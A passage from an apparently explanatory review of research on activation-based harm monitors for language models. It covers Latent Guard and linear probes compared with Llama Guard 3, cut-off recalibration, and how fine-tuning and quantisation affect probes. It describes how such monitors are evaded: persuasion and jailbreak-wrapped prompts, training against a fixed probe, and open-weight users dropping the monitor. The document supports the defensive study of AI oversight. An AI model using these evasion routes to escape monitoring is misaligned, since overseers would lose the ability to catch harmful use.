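Latent Guard did worse than Llama Guard 3 on ToxicChat, a collection of real conversations between users and a chatbot. On a moderation dataset from OpenAI, which sorts harmful texts into eight categories, the Qwen 2 and Llama 3 versions of Latent Guard recognised 20% to 53% of the texts in each category, while Llama Guard 3 recognised 50% to 94%. The Llama 2 version recognised 80% to 94%. Zhao and colleagues suggest that it did better because Llama 2's harmfulness directions differ less between categories, so an unfamiliar kind of harm is less likely to lie far from the harmful mean.

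The researchers then added a small number of harmful examples from the new dataset to the harmful mean, such as 50 from its category of sexual content. Qwen 2 and Llama 3 now recognised between 83% and 96% of the texts in each category, and beat Llama Guard 3 in most of them. These figures again cover only harmful texts. Many items in the dataset are not instructions, so the added examples may have moved the mean towards the dataset's style of writing. The detector might then also flag the dataset's harmless texts, and the paper does not report how often this happens.

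Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, tested Latent Guard, taking false alarms into account. They rebuilt it on 15 instruction-tuned models and sent each one 2,248 reworded prompts. Some were harmful requests written in slang or wrapped in a persuasive argument. Others were harmless requests with an alarming word swapped in or with jailbreak-style wrapping.

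To compare detectors fairly, they counted how many harmless prompts each model refused, typically about 4.5%. They then set every detector's cut-off so that it flagged as many harmless prompts as the model refused, and counted how many harmful prompts it caught. The table shows the median over the 15 models.

| Detector | AUROC | Harmful prompts caught |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own refusal | – | 32% |
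| Latent Guard at the last instruction token | 0.62 | 23% |
| Latent Guard moved to the last template token | 0.78 | 44% |
| Word-frequency classifier | 0.75 | 24% |
| Linear probe at the last instruction token, 2,000 examples of each kind | 0.81 | 32% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.81 | 40% |

In the later study, the published version of Latent Guard caught fewer harmful prompts than the models already refused, and Llama Guard 3 beat it on every model. This contradicts the original comparison, even for persuasion prompts. The two studies used different test sets and methods. The original study counted what each detector caught at a fixed cut-off, while the later one compared detectors at the same false-alarm rate. A detector that flags more prompts of every kind, including harmless ones, gains an advantage from this only under the original method.

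The version at the last template token did best, but Mishra and colleagues found that its score tracked each model's own decision to refuse. When one model refused a prompt and another answered it, the score tended to be higher in the model that refused. Such a monitor can detect when a model nearly refused, but it cannot catch a request that the model is fully willing to answer.

The study did not include fine-tuned models, but a score that depends on the decision to refuse would probably lose much of its advantage once fine-tuning has removed refusal. The score at the last instruction token depends less on that decision, so it should be less affected, but it was the weaker detector. The researchers found no layer at either position where Latent Guard's score was both independent of the model's decision and a better detector than its refusals.

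The linear probe on the activations clearly outperformed a text classifier only on persuasion prompts, where its AUROC was 0.11 higher. The researchers trained the text classifier on the same examples, using sentence embeddings, which are numerical summaries of a text from a separate model. The probe's advantage held in all 15 models but required 2,000 labelled examples of each kind.

### Resetting the cut-off with harmless prompts

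Fine-tuning on harmful examples often shifts a probe's scores past its original cut-off, so a provider has to reset the cut-off for each fine-tuned model. Lee and colleagues did this using only 100 harmless prompts. They left the probe's weights unchanged, ran the prompts through the fine-tuned model, and set the new cut-off at the 95th percentile of the prompts' scores, so about 5% of harmless requests should score above it.

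Suppose the original cut-off is zero, and fine-tuning has lowered all scores so that 95 of the 100 harmless prompts score below −3.4, which becomes the new cut-off. A harmful request that now scores −2 triggers an alarm, though it would have gone undetected with the old cut-off. Harmless prompts are enough to set the false alarm rate, but the share of harmful requests the monitor catches depends on how far their scores still lie above those of harmless prompts.

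The researchers first tested recalibration at four depths in four models, each fine-tuned on 100 harmful examples, using the same prompts on which they had fitted the probe. Accuracy after recalibration ranged from 0.45 to 0.97, compared with 0.33 for calling every prompt harmless. Accuracy usually fell with depth. In OLMo-2-7B, it was 0.96–0.97 at layer 9 and 0.63–0.70 at layer 24. Recalibration also made some results worse, including four of the twelve for Llama-3.1-8B.

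A stricter test on Llama-3.1-8B used separate prompts to fit the probe, set the cut-off and measure the result. It measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of harmful prompts flagged and the share of harmless prompts passed, so guessing scores 0.5. Mean balanced accuracy over four depths and three training runs rose from 0.602 to 0.713, though the gain at the shallowest layer was too small to distinguish from chance. The monitor flagged between 4% and 9% of new harmless prompts, close to the 5% target. At that rate of false alarms, a balanced accuracy of 0.713 means the monitor caught about half of the harmful prompts.

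Lee and colleagues also recalibrated the probe for a model they had fine-tuned on harmless data. The probe's balanced accuracy fell by 0.5 to 6.3 percentage points, so recalibrating a monitor that still works can make it slightly less accurate. They describe the recovery as partial and leave open whether the probe can support a defence.

Harmful requests are probably rare in ordinary use. If 100 of 100,000 requests were harmful, a monitor that catches half of them at a 5% false-alarm rate would block 50 harmful requests and about 5,000 harmless ones. *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (2025) proposes that a provider reject a prompt or a fine-tuning dataset outright only when a probe's score is above a high threshold, and send those in a middle band to another, more resource-intensive safeguard for review.

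### Whether the monitor is robust to fine-tuning

Zhao and colleagues call Latent Guard robust to the fine-tuning they tested, because the belief of harmfulness hardly changed. The need for recalibration does not necessarily contradict this, since the two studies tested different things. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, adds evidence from the kind of fine-tuning customers routinely do. He fitted linear probes on the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, then applied them unchanged after the models had been fine-tuned or quantised (stored with lower-precision weights to save memory).

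| | Zhao and colleagues | Lee and colleagues | Duan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | Last instruction token | Last input token | Last input token |
| Layers | Average over all | Four, separately | Six, separately |
| Fine-tuning data | 50 to 400 harmful examples | 100 harmful examples | General instructions, safety data or privacy data |
| Test requests | Harmful only | Harmful and harmless | Harmful and harmless |
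| Result | Scores almost unchanged | Ranking mostly kept, cut-off often useless | Ranking often worse |

The claim of robustness therefore rests on plain harmful requests, scored at a position where refusal has less influence. It does not cover false alarms after fine-tuning, or the persuasion prompts and unfamiliar texts that already caused problems in the intact models. Nobody appears to have tested Latent Guard itself on fine-tuned models with both harmful and harmless requests, which would show whether its cut-off of zero still works.

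In Duan's tests, only 1.9% of probes lost 0.05 or more AUROC after quantisation, compared with 43% after LoRA fine-tuning. These figures pool four kinds of monitor, of which the one for personal information failed most often. Harm probes lost at least 0.05 in 36% of tests, a figure that includes quantised models, and most of these losses followed training on safety data. A provider that fine-tunes a model to refuse more reliably could therefore weaken its own harm monitor.

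Tsatsos was more hopeful, concluding that auditors can reuse a base model's probes on its successors. They may have differed partly because his probes averaged over several tokens, while Duan's used only the final token of the formatted prompt.

The damage in Duan's study was mostly repairable, because newly trained probes recovered nearly all of the lost AUROC. He also found a repair that needs no labels. It runs the same unlabelled prompts through the original and the fine-tuned model and uses the paired activations to fit a matrix *A* that converts the fine-tuned model's activations back into approximately the original ones. The old probe, with weights *w* and constant *b*, then scores an activation *x* as

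*s* = *w* · (*Ax*) + *b*

This repaired all 111 of the probes that needed it, and harm probes returned to an AUROC of 0.954–0.958, compared with 0.951 originally. The repair failed when Duan fitted the matrix on mismatched pairs of activations, so the result depends on a real correspondence between the two models. The standard for success was loose, since a probe counted as repaired if it recovered half of what it had lost or exceeded 0.70. Duan also did not test models fine-tuned on harmful examples.

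A provider that has the original model could instead run it on every incoming request and apply the original probe there. Fine-tuning cannot affect that score, so this would work without a matrix or a new cut-off, even if the fine-tuned model no longer recognised harm. However, the provider would have to process each prompt twice. Fine-tuning also cannot affect an external classifier such as Llama Guard 3, because it works only from the text. The surviving signal is therefore valuable mainly because using it takes little extra compute.

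### Who can enforce a monitor

A monitor protects only if whoever runs the model keeps it on. The clearest example of a party that can do this is a company that offers fine-tuning as a service and runs the resulting models on its own computers. Customers supply training data and receive replies, but never hold the weights. The company can compute the harm score for each request, whether it comes from the customer or the customer's own users, and withhold the reply when the score is high. It can also maintain the monitor by running harmless prompts through each fine-tuned model and comparing the activations with those of the original.

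Customers of such a service could not easily remove the monitor, but they could try to evade it. Some disguised requests look harmless to the model until it starts to answer, so a provider could score the reply as well as the request. The probes on replies would need their own maintenance. In a small test by Duan, their AUROC fell by 0.08 after the models were updated, compared with 0.03 for probes on prompts.

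A provider should also keep the monitor out of the training objective, since *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* found that models trained against a fixed probe evade it and remain harmful. Someone who controls the training code can train against the probe directly, but a customer who can only upload examples cannot.

A company that downloads an open-weight model, fine-tunes it and offers it to the public can, like the hosting provider, read the model's activations and block users' requests. It may want to do this if its fine-tuning has accidentally weakened refusal. The original developer can require it to do so only through a licence or the law.

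A developer that has released a model's weights cannot force someone who runs the model privately to use a monitor. The monitor is separate software, so that person can leave it out or ignore its score. Building the check into the weights would not help, because the same person can fine-tune the weights again.
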